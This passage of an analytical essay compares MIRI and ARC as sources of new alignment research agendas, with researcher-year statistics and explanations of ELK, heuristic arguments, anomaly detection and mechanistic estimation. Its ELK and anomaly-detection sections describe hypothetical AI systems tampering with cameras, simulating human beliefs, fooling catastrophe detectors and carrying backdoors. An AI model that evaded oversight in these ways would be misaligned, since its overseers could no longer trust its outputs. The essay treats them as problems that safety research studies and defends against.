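Associates add only a little to MIRI's total. If Kosoy, Armstrong and a third associate, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, each gave a quarter of their time for eight years, they would add six researcher-years. That brings MIRI's total to about 66 years of theory, or 122 years with the engineers included. ARC has provided at most about 18, so MIRI trained people for between three and a half and seven times as long.

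MIRI's workshops reached far more people, but briefly. In 2019 it ran eight workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, each lasting four and a half days. If twenty people came to each, the 160 participants spent a combined total of about three working years there. MIRI drew most of its hires and job trials from these workshops, and said that other AI safety organisations had hired from them too. A separate summer programme catered more to mathematicians, and in 2019 it included a day for writing up ideas about alignment for publication. According to Manifund's *Understanding Trust*, Demski mentored in the summer programme several times, and later mentored students in three programmes run by other organisations.

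People could also take up MIRI's problems without working there. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI launched an online forum for agent foundations research in 2014 and held several workshops in 2015 on decision theory and on reasoning under logical uncertainty. In 2019 MIRI also published a field guide for individual researchers and new groups. Under the definition, anyone who founded an agenda after a week at a workshop or after reading the forum is an adopter and isn't counted toward MIRI's total. But adopters probably explain some of the impression that MIRI has many descendants, because outsiders can't easily distinguish them from researchers who trained there.

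### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five MIRI researchers founded an agenda, the rate assumed earlier for ARC's leavers. Eight ARC researchers with the same chance would produce no founder about 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). Or suppose that MIRI produced six agendas in 150 researcher-years, which is one every 25 years. At the same rate, we'd expect one agenda from ARC if it had provided 25 researcher-years. When events are rare and independent and the expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), which is about 37 percent when *m* is one.

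The actual numbers further weaken the case for a real difference. Besides Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's long-time executive director, sixteen people stand out in the public record as MIRI theorists or candidates for this count. They are the candidates other than Shlegeris, plus Fallenstein, Appel, Armstrong, Kumar, Sam Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If six of the sixteen founded agendas, the rate is 37.5 percent, which is extraordinarily high. Even at that rate, there is a 39 percent chance that neither of the two people who may have left ARC early enough to qualify would found an agenda. If Kosoy is the only founder, the chance is 88 percent.

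Counting by researcher-years gives a similar result. The next table shows how often ARC would have produced no agendas in its 18 researcher-years if it had produced them at MIRI's rate.

| Agendas credited to MIRI | Expected at ARC, using MIRI's theorists only | Chance of none at ARC | Chance of none, counting MIRI's engineers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 76% | 86% |
| 6 | 1.64 | 19% | 41% |
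| 8 | 2.18 | 11% | 31% |

Statisticians usually want a figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance, and all of these are well above that. The bottom row is also unfair to ARC, because Robinson would soon count under the loose rule used there.

These calculations treat MIRI's rate as exactly known, but MIRI may have been lucky too. Pooling the two groups allows for this. Together they did 84 years of theory, 66 of them at MIRI. If eight agendas were distributed at random across those years, the probability that all eight would come from MIRI is (66/84)^8, or about 15 percent.

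Without its short visits and the training it has done since June 2025, ARC's total falls to about 8.6 researcher-years. With six agendas credited to MIRI, ARC would then have had a 46 percent chance of producing none, even if its researchers founded agendas at the same rate as MIRI's.

ARC is so small that it would probably have founded no agendas whether its true rate was the same as MIRI's or far lower, so this evidence doesn't show that the two groups are equally good at producing founders. If MIRI's rate is six agendas in 66 researcher-years, ARC would need about 33 researcher-years before the chance of founding none at that rate fell to 5 percent. With five researchers, it would reach that total around the end of 2029.

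### What the counts cannot settle

MIRI's head start matters even apart from the extra researcher-years. Demski and Garrabrant left and became independent eleven years after MIRI turned to agent foundations, and ARC will not be eleven years old until 2032.

MIRI explained the departures by saying that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the agent foundations team, no longer expected such work to produce results in time. Its leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship, then decided against it. If they had kept the team on staff, Demski would still be doing much the same research, but no rule would count him as a founder. ARC still employs most of its theorists. A group can therefore score higher on a count of independent agendas by giving up on theory. This is one reason to prefer the stricter rule, which leaves out people who carried on with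 the same work.

Some MIRI researchers also arrived with their own ideas. When MIRI hired the programmer Edward Kmett in 2018, it said it was freeing him to pursue his existing passion, programming languages that are both fast and reliable. Hubinger joined planning to continue work he had already started. According to Manifund's page for Demski's project, he was not a coauthor of the logical induction paper, although Garrabrant's history of the result mentions him repeatedly. If MIRI selected people who would have founded agendas anyway, the number of agendas they founded reflects its hiring more than its training.

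How MIRI managed its researchers may have mattered too. MIRI described a fairly flat structure in which its mathematical research followed "individual models and research taste", and it didn't expect everyone to see the problem the same way. At ARC in 2023, researchers mostly worked on pieces of a problem that ARC had already divided up. People used to choosing their own problems plausibly find it easier to do so after leaving. But that freedom also gave MIRI researchers with new ideas little reason to leave, which would have lowered MIRI's count.

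Selective memory also distorts the comparison. The nine candidates still come up in discussions of alignment. Fallenstein, Herreshoff and LaVictoire come up less often, and anyone who left the field after a year or two may not come up at all. If we remember the founders and forget the rest, MIRI's rate looks higher than it was. ARC's list is short, so we are less likely to forget people on it, though few records of its early visitors remain.

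The count may also miss agendas that came from MIRI's private work. MIRI's main programme from 2017 to 2020 was largely secret. Most new hires worked on it, but no theoretical agenda is known to have grown out of it. Kosoy and Demski both came out of the smaller part of MIRI's research that was published. With so few cases this could be coincidence, but it fits the suggestion that unpublished research is hard for anyone to build on.

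### What MIRI thought of its own research

Founding many agendas does not show that MIRI's research was right, and MIRI's leaders have been harsh about what it achieved. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the private programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, and in the same update MIRI called Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year.

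Three years later, MIRI was also pessimistic about alignment research in general. It judged that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most work avoided the core difficulties. It made policy and communications its priorities. By December 2024, it still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

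These judgements are mainly about the speed of the work, not whether its results, such as a theorem about self-trust, are true. MIRI praised the agent foundations team's work when it let the team go. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change of direction. Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, argued in a note to the 2024 strategy that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

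A reader replying to MIRI's strategy update objected that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. The reader took this as a reason not to despair yet. It is also a reason to be careful about judging a group by how many agendas come out of it, since agendas that share the group's assumptions can all fail if those assumptions are wrong. Kosoy's and Demski's programmes both rest on MIRI's view that we need a mathematical theory of agents before we can safely build powerful ones. If ARC is right that we can find algorithms that work in every plausible case without first having such a theory, MIRI's additional agendas will have done less for alignment than their number suggests.

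## How the worst-case method and its changing problems affected what could be inherited

Kosoy and Demski each had a mathematical framework to keep developing outside MIRI. Someone leaving ARC in 2022 could take a carefully described problem and a collection of proposals that ARC had shown could fail. By mid-2026, there was a theorem, public code and a list of open questions to take. ARC restated its central problem several times in between, so anyone who left during those years knew a version that their colleagues soon replaced.

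### One round of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond. The AI plans like the camera-based AI in Christiano's essay on method. A part called the predictor forecasts the footage that each plan would produce, and people rate that footage. A highly rated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its internal calculations must somehow reflect that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means extracting that information from the predictor.

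ARC's first idea was to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only in simple cases where they can tell what happened. At least two very different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the room into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people are right, so the training data can't separate them. After a theft too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

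ARC runs its cycle of proposals and failure stories as a game between a builder and a breaker. For example, the builder might propose penalising computation time. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so the direct translator only has to look it up, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the video. If the lookup is faster, the penalty should make training favour the direct translator.

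The breaker needs only one plausible case where reading the answer from the predictor is slower than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that keeps a separate record of what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator then has to check position after position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten million positions and that imitating the person takes a thousand steps. The penalty then favours the human simulator. The builder could add training cases in which the person's reasoning is much harder to imitate, but that works only if direct translation saves more time than any other change to the human simulator, which isn't guaranteed. Under ARC's rules this is enough to reject the penalty, even if real predictors rarely work this way.

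Other rounds concerned the training data. People could operate the vault themselves and try to fool an observer, which would let them correctly label some tampering that the observer would miss. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more thorough observer. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but training a predictor might be a far more efficient way to acquire the same knowledge than anything resembling human science. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. This possibility led ARC to the narrower problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to human ones, called ontology identification.

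### What a rejected proposal leaves behind

Most mathematical theory gives later researchers a result they can build on. If a theorem covers networks of a fixed depth, the next person can ask what happens as the depth grows, and the original theorem holds whatever the answer is. The round about the computation-time penalty left only a reason not to rely on it. It didn't produce a slightly better penalty for others to improve, because ARC rejects a method that fails in one plausible case just as it rejects one that fails in most. When ARC published the report, it described the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seemed difficult.

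Deciding whether a counterexample succeeds also takes judgement. In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his failure stories with the hard cases that theoretical computer scientists study. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network of points and lines can write out every point and line. Nobody can specify a story about the world so completely, and Christiano expected this to make it much harder to interest traditional theorists. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visitor's related difficulty: ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

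A good objection is that counterexamples can also be reused. Anyone with a new proposal can ask whether it would rule out the human simulator. In its *ELK prize results*, ARC gave an honourable mention to a strategy that starts from that question. The strategy compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same video. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ.

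A single counterexample can also rule out a whole family of methods. Debate and iterated amplification are proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI. Christiano and his coauthors argued that neither would solve ELK, even if someone overcame all of their many technical difficulties.

Christiano's most encouraging precedent is cryptography. Early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories gradually became exact definitions that later cryptographers could prove theorems about. He felt that alignment research was groping towards a similarly precise problem.

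ELK had not reached that stage when ARC moved on to other formulations. In a later overview, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the report. A researcher who left in 2022 could have taught others to play builder and breaker and warned them about a dozen dead ends. To start a separate programme, they would also have needed a new idea about what to build.

### Heuristic arguments and their uses

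In late 2022 ARC turned to a more mathematical question. The paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the presumption of independence starts from the common habit in mathematics of treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. Suppose A, B and C are each true half the time, independently, and we want to know how often "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if the brackets were independent the answer would be 1/16. But B appears in both, so the whole statement is true exactly when A, B and C all are, which happens 1/8 of the time.

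The reasoning that gives 1/16 is a heuristic argument, which we should revise once somebody points out the repeated B. ARC hoped the general procedure it was looking for would also work on neural networks, which are just large calculations. An explanation of a network would describe the structure that a naive estimate misses. The explanation might be as long as the network and impossible for a person to follow, but an algorithm could use it.

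ARC had two main uses in mind. One, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), can be illustrated with the diamond example. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, and a good explanation of the footage would include that reason. If a robber later hacks the camera to show the diamond, the footage looks normal but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, so ARC would flag the case. This would not require translating all the predictor's concepts into human ones.

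MAD could also protect a catastrophe detector, a separate system that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or safe (0). Let C(x) be the detector's label for the model's output on input x, and let A(x) be 1 when the model gets a safe label for an unusual reason. ARC would train the model to reduce the average of max(C(x), A(x)), so that fooling the detector would be penalized as much as causing a catastrophe.

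Low probability estimation (LPE) deals with failures too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when ten independent conditions all hold, each with probability 0.1. The catastrophe then has probability 10^−10, and we'd need about ten billion random tests to see one. Someone who knew about the ten conditions could measure them separately. About 900 tests would give each probability to within roughly 10 percent, and multiplying the ten results would give the answer to within about a third. This works only if the conditions really are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 0.1, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion.

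ARC reported that, in its LPE experiments on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. The method didn't beat red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that cause the rare behaviour.

Both uses rely on the no-coincidence principle, because a surprising result with no reason behind it would have no explanation to find. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. If it acts like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in 8!, or 1 in 40,320. On four bits the chance is about 1 in 21 trillion. If someone found a large, random-looking circuit that changed nothing, we'd look for a hidden reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

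Matolcsi doubted the principle, citing the Hadamard conjecture. According to the conjecture, every size divisible by four has a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could find no simple reason why it should be. If the principle is true, either the conjecture is false or everybody has missed a simple reason for it.

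Someone who left ARC in 2023 or 2024 could have continued the search for a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which Neyman had already pursued in his thesis. The question is clear, and mathematicians might care about it whether or not it helps with alignment. It is also an enormous project. Matolcsi noted that people have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without anyone creating a formal language for them, and that ARC had made the project a lower priority. Anyone who continued this work would also have had trouble judging their progress. ARC later acknowledged that it had been producing estimates with no particular benchmark for deciding when they were good enough.

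### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as its benchmark. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so if the outputs typically vary by about 1, an error of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 runs (1/0.01²). The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well with the same computation.

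A mechanistic method works from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a function takes ten bits, and so has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. We check 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/1,024, or about 0.098, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the 924 unchecked inputs. If the function really does always equal 1, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that a short explanation exists, and an estimator with that explanation should output 1. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

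The main 2025 version of the principle makes the following claims about every architecture, or type of network:

- One estimator works for the whole architecture.
- For every setting of the network's parameters, there is an explanation whose length is at most a constant times the number of parameters.
- With that explanation and an error tolerance ε, the estimator takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
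- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.

If ARC asked only for the network's average output over all inputs, an explanation could simply state the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe the network's structure.

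An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a second algorithm that uses information from the training process to build the explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total compute would double, which ARC calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The main version is partly worst-case, because it covers every setting of the parameters, including the most deceptive, and partly average-case, because it averages the error over contexts. The version that Winer presents first in his overview is average-case throughout, since an estimator only has to match sampling over random instances of an architecture. Random networks have little structure to explain, so the estimator usually doesn't need an explanation. ARC's finished results are in this easier setting.

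### An estimator for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, but the estimator can read them, and it estimates that particular network's average output over random inputs.

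For example, one can calculate a single neuron's average output without sampling. Let *a* and *b* be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let *z* = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. The variance of *z* is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so *z* is also standard normal, and the average of ReLU(*z*) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 draws to get within 0.01 of this value.

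In deeper networks the exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down. The estimator keeps a summary of it in the form of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method, called cumulant propagation, has four steps:

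1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, *K*, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and every other cumulant is zero.
2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights, as in the example of *z*.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well over the values the neuron usually takes (a truncated Hermite expansion), and use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the result.
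4. Repeat this through all the layers, and return the estimated average at the end.

This basic recipe is too inaccurate. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so leaving out small terms does little harm there, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues calculate more carefully wherever the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. When *K* is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises part of the next order. Making the network wider didn't reduce the error without these adjustments, but with them the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the width. With *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error by a factor of eight.

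They also found a more compact way to store the higher-order cumulants, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of *n*. For sufficiently small errors, the estimator reaches the same accuracy as sampling with about 1/*n* of the computation. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and experiments suggest the method works for ReLU too. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the estimator did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

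The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 percent. With the same amount of computation, sampling would almost always produce no such event and give an estimate of zero.

The main limitation is that the estimator needs random weights. The inputs also have to come from a distribution with a known formula. When Wu and colleagues used the estimator to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as training proceeds. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the permitted error is tiny. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code a small share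 of those operations takes most of the time.

Someone leaving ARC could do much more with this result than with a rejected ELK proposal. Each of its limitations is an open problem with a clear test of success, and researchers can work on it without sharing ARC's views on alignment. The result also connects to existing research, since people outside ARC had already used second-order versions of the method. Some of ARC's other results were harder to build on. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on a related theorem, states that ARC was fairly confident of the theorem's proof but hadn't written it down.

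### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

Matolcsi expected the plan to fail on trained networks, mainly because of what ARC calls empirical regularities. For example, the language model GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason is in American history, which is not inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if we can accept brute facts, we could also accept as one that the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to, and we would learn nothing about whether it is deceiving us.

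When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a fixed computing budget and a scoring rule that favoured the parts that mattered for safety, rather than draw a sharp line between facts to accept and facts to explain. He called the problem of how to spend this budget "capacity allocation", and thought ARC had to solve it to explain anything interesting. For example, suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not what connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception.

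ARC had considered working backwards from a reliable but slow catastrophe detector to find which parts of the model could trigger it. Matolcsi said ARC had no actual method for doing this. He gave the ambitious version of the agenda roughly zero chance of working.

An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that the best case for the work was that a theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if ARC could develop it well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. The researcher described MAD and LPE as test cases that ARC might revise. But after discussing the matter with others, the same researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid empirical regularities, because real models learn from real data.

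In 2026, after his return, Christiano wrote that ARC probably no longer needs anything like capacity allocation to explain a network. ARC now hopes to build a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure that training produced in the network. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would use more computation on questions that depend on them.

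ARC has also become stricter about brute facts, the facts it would accept without explanation. It used to think these might have to include some regularities within a calculation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano now expects ARC to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games. ARC would then accept only facts about the outside world, and would look for the simplest set that accounts for the network's performance. That set could include "Obama follows Barack", but ARC would have to explain "This model always behaves nicely" because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

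This answers Matolcsi's example, but part of his problem remains. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model, a choice he calls a capacity allocation question. He hopes to settle it by learning whatever is needed to predict how well the network does in training, though ARC has spent less time on this. He also says the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC can't yet explain a trained network of any real complexity, so we can't tell whether the new plan avoids the obstacle or only postpones it.

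The exchange also shows how quickly someone's knowledge of the agenda can go out of date after they leave ARC. Matolcsi described the agenda as he had known it in January 2025, and within two years ARC had dropped some of the assumptions he was criticising. A commenter, probably Matolcsi, replied to Christiano's update with thanks, but described himself as too far out of the loop to engage constructively.

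### Which problems ARC can share

Winer lists five ingredients of ARC's plan. They differ greatly in how easily someone could work on them elsewhere.

| Ingredient | State in 2026 | Could someone take it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of calculation | Working algorithms for several random cases | Yes, and ARC wants academics to take separate cases |
| Finding structure and giving it to the estimator as advice | No non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands | Only as an open-ended question |
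| Handling real-world data | Specific technical questions that ARC has barely studied | Not yet, because they require too much background |
| Deciding what to align an AI to | Very little recent work | Only by someone who knows both ARC's methods and the wider field |
| MAD (optional) | No mathematical conjecture | There is no precise problem to take |

Winer thinks ARC could eventually divide the real-data work into pieces for academics, and his simplest example is already fairly self-contained. Suppose a function's inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the function's average output mechanistically, which gives a smaller error than running the function on the same samples and averaging the outputs. Winer is comfortable using samples to learn about the world because nobody has optimised nature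 to fool us, but training may have optimised a model to do that.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is much further from being something ARC could hand to other researchers. It was originally the main link between heuristic explanations and the stolen diamond. Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but it is mostly on hold while they work out why models perform well.

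### One problem or several?

ARC can reasonably describe these changes as successive reductions of one problem. ELK was meant to reveal hidden tampering. MAD would solve ELK by detecting when good-looking footage had an unusual cause. Heuristic explanations would make MAD possible, and the MSP gives a standard for judging those explanations. Some of the mathematics has also lasted. Cumulant propagation first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper, four years before Wu and colleagues proved that a version of it could outperform sampling.

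But these are looser than mathematical reductions, in which solving one problem provably solves another. In ARC's published diagram of its research, an arrow between two problems means only that solving one should help with the other. Even if ARC had an estimator that matched sampling on every random network, solving ELK would still require handling trained networks and real data, and finding a way to tell good reasons for a safe-looking output from bad ones.

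The move to average-case results raises the same question. Training selects a network's weights, possibly in ways that make the network deceptive, so a guarantee about typical random weights doesn't cover a trained network. ARC hopes to reduce the trained case to the average case. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games with no training data. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all its weights. If an explanation captured how training produced a network, the network might look like a typical product of that process, and average-case methods would apply to it.

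Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked. There is also a known obstacle to finding the explanation after training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its code than from running it. A model's weights might be scrambled in the same way, so ARC wants to observe training as it happens.

ARC's purpose has stayed the same while the problem its researchers work on has changed, and ARC has not shown that solving the current problem would solve the original one. This can fairly be called one agenda, but for a researcher who leaves, the current problem matters more than the purpose because it determines which tools and results they know how to use.

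Even so, changing problems can't fully explain why no one founded a descendant agenda. When a group drops a question, its former members can take it up and more easily show that they are working independently. ARC dropped both ELK and the formal theory of heuristic arguments, but no former ARC researcher is known to have built a programme around either. People who watched ARC struggle with these questions may have been the least likely to want to continue them. Matolcsi says he left because he had become so sceptical of the agenda.

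The MSP is easier to continue working on after leaving ARC, but harder to turn into a new agenda. ARC has defined what success would be, so a former researcher could spend years extending the estimator to transformers or deeper networks. Under the definition used here, this would still be work on ARC's agenda. To start their own, the researcher would have to find a different problem that the estimates could solve.

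## What ARC published and who built on it

ARC released at least 18 papers and substantial posts on alignment theory between its founding in April 2021 and November 2026, 13 of them in June 2024 or later. For most of ARC's first three years, outsiders who wanted to build on its work had little published material besides the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and one mathematical paper. Late publication therefore probably delayed outside adoption. It is a much weaker explanation for why ARC's own trainees founded no agendas, since they could learn about unpublished work from colleagues.

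### A count by year

The table draws on LessWrong's index of posts about ARC and on ARC's blog. A paper and the post announcing it count as one item. Job adverts, contest announcements, interviews, evaluation reports and work by people outside ARC don't count.

| Year | Papers | Other research posts | Statements of the overall plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | Whether honesty generalises (July); counterexamples to ELK proposals (December) | ELK report (December) | 3 |
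| 2022 | Presumption of independence (November) | ELK prize results (March) | None | 2 |
| 2023 | None | None | None | 0 |
| 2024 | Backdoors (September); iterated expectations (September or October); rare model outputs (October) | Heuristic explanations (June); tail risk (September) | Hilton's overview (October) | 6 |
| 2025 | None | No-coincidence conjecture | Matching sampling principle (November) | 2 |
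| 2026 | Wide random networks (May) | Tiny trained models (January); random products (May) | Winer's overview; Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (August) | 5 |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 are minimums, because LessWrong's index omits several of ARC's later posts and may omit earlier ones too. A few missing posts would shorten the gap in the middle of the table, but probably not close it. The next paper came 22 months after the 2022 one, and the index has no theoretical post from ARC between November 2022 and June 2024.

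ARC said little publicly in 2023, but Christiano offered prizes for some mathematical problems in May, and Mark Xu gave the podcast AXRP a long interview about mechanistic anomaly detection in July. A determined outsider could have learned a good deal from the interview, though it would have been harder to base a proof on it than on a paper.

The list is short partly because the staff was small. ARC's trainees put in about 18 researcher-years, so the group released roughly one item per researcher-year, which isn't obviously slow for mathematical work. It released only one paper for every three or four researcher-years.

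The busiest period began with a post about combining interpretability with formal verification, which Hilton's LessWrong profile dates to 25 June 2024. ARC then announced three papers on its blog in the six weeks from 6 September. One was about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Part of the reason for studying them was that a deceptive AI might work in a similar way. Another followed up the 2022 paper by looking for a version of the law of iterated expectations that applies to heuristic estimates. In ordinary probability, this law implies that people shouldn't expect new information to raise or lower their estimate on average.

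In the third paper, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called its first empirical one, researchers estimated how often a language model would choose a particular, very unlikely next word. It came out three and a half years after ARC's founding. Five days after announcing it, ARC published Hilton's overview, which explained how the recent releases fitted together. The team then moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton that the research organisation FAR.AI hosts. ARC didn't follow the paper with a series of experiments.

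The 2024 releases began two months after Christiano left for government, but papers like these usually take longer than a few months, so much of the research was probably under way before he left. The timing is therefore weak evidence that his colleagues found it easier to publish without him.

Eric Neyman introduced the matching sampling principle (MSP) in *ARC progress update* in November 2025. ARC released no new papers that year, although one of its researchers thought progress was the fastest since 2022. The proof for wide random networks followed in May 2026. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about that proof, ARC explained that it started with random networks because they are the simplest and because every network is random before training.

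Also in May, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues published *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which reported methods that work on several other problems. One is to estimate the share of all possible true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. If each clause of the formula counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the product of the clauses is 1 only when the whole formula is true, so the average product over all assignments is that share. The same approach works for the chance that a random point satisfies a list of inequalities. They presented the post as an interim update and attached more detailed notes, so other researchers didn't have to wait for a finished paper.

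### Unwritten plans

ARC published almost no account of its overall plan between the ELK report in December 2021 and Hilton's overview in October 2024, and it changed its central problem during that time. In December 2022, a user asked on LessWrong how ARC was planning to use ELK. In a mid-2025 job advert, ARC still referred applicants to the ELK report for its high-level agenda, while explaining that it had spent the previous couple of years mostly on a kind of heuristic reasoning.

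David Matolcsi, who joined ARC in October 2023, wrote that it had never put many of its main research questions in writing, which left outsiders, and even potential applicants, with a poor picture of its agenda. Shortly after joining, he volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans, and ARC was very supportive. He started drafting but kept putting it off because he didn't feel he understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking well enough, and he finished only after he had left. He apologised for the delay and considered his unfinished write-ups a big part of why ARC had communicated so little.

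Matolcsi is probably too hard on himself. ARC had already gone almost a year without releasing a theory paper when he arrived, and Hilton published an overview while Matolcsi was still working on his. But his account suggests that ARC's main problem was a shortage of people able and willing to explain the plan. MIRI, by contrast, deliberately kept its main programme private from 2017.

Even ARC's published overviews soon became outdated. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer writes that the two most recent public discussions of its research, by Hilton and Matolcsi, left out much of what ARC now considers central. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put off a longer explanation of ARC's approach and planned to write more in the following months. One of his fullest explanations of how the plan had changed is a comment under Matolcsi's post from the year before, where few people would look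 for it.

Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made a related complaint in November 2026. Introducing three lectures by Christiano that the two released, he said his only frustration with Christiano was that he "hasn't published much publicly" in recent years. His complaint is weaker evidence about ARC than Matolcsi's, because Christiano spent much of that time in government while ARC was publishing more than before. The lectures cover the risk of an AI takeover and what to do about it, so they add little to the public record of ARC's mathematics.

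### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC took about two years to publish one idea it considered important. According to the LessWrong version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and its confidence in its whole agenda depended at least partly on the conjecture being true. By the time Neyman presented it to other researchers in 2025, ARC hadn't worked on it directly for a while.

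The conjecture is a precise version of the no-coincidence principle for reversible circuits, which rearrange the possible strings of 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros has an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

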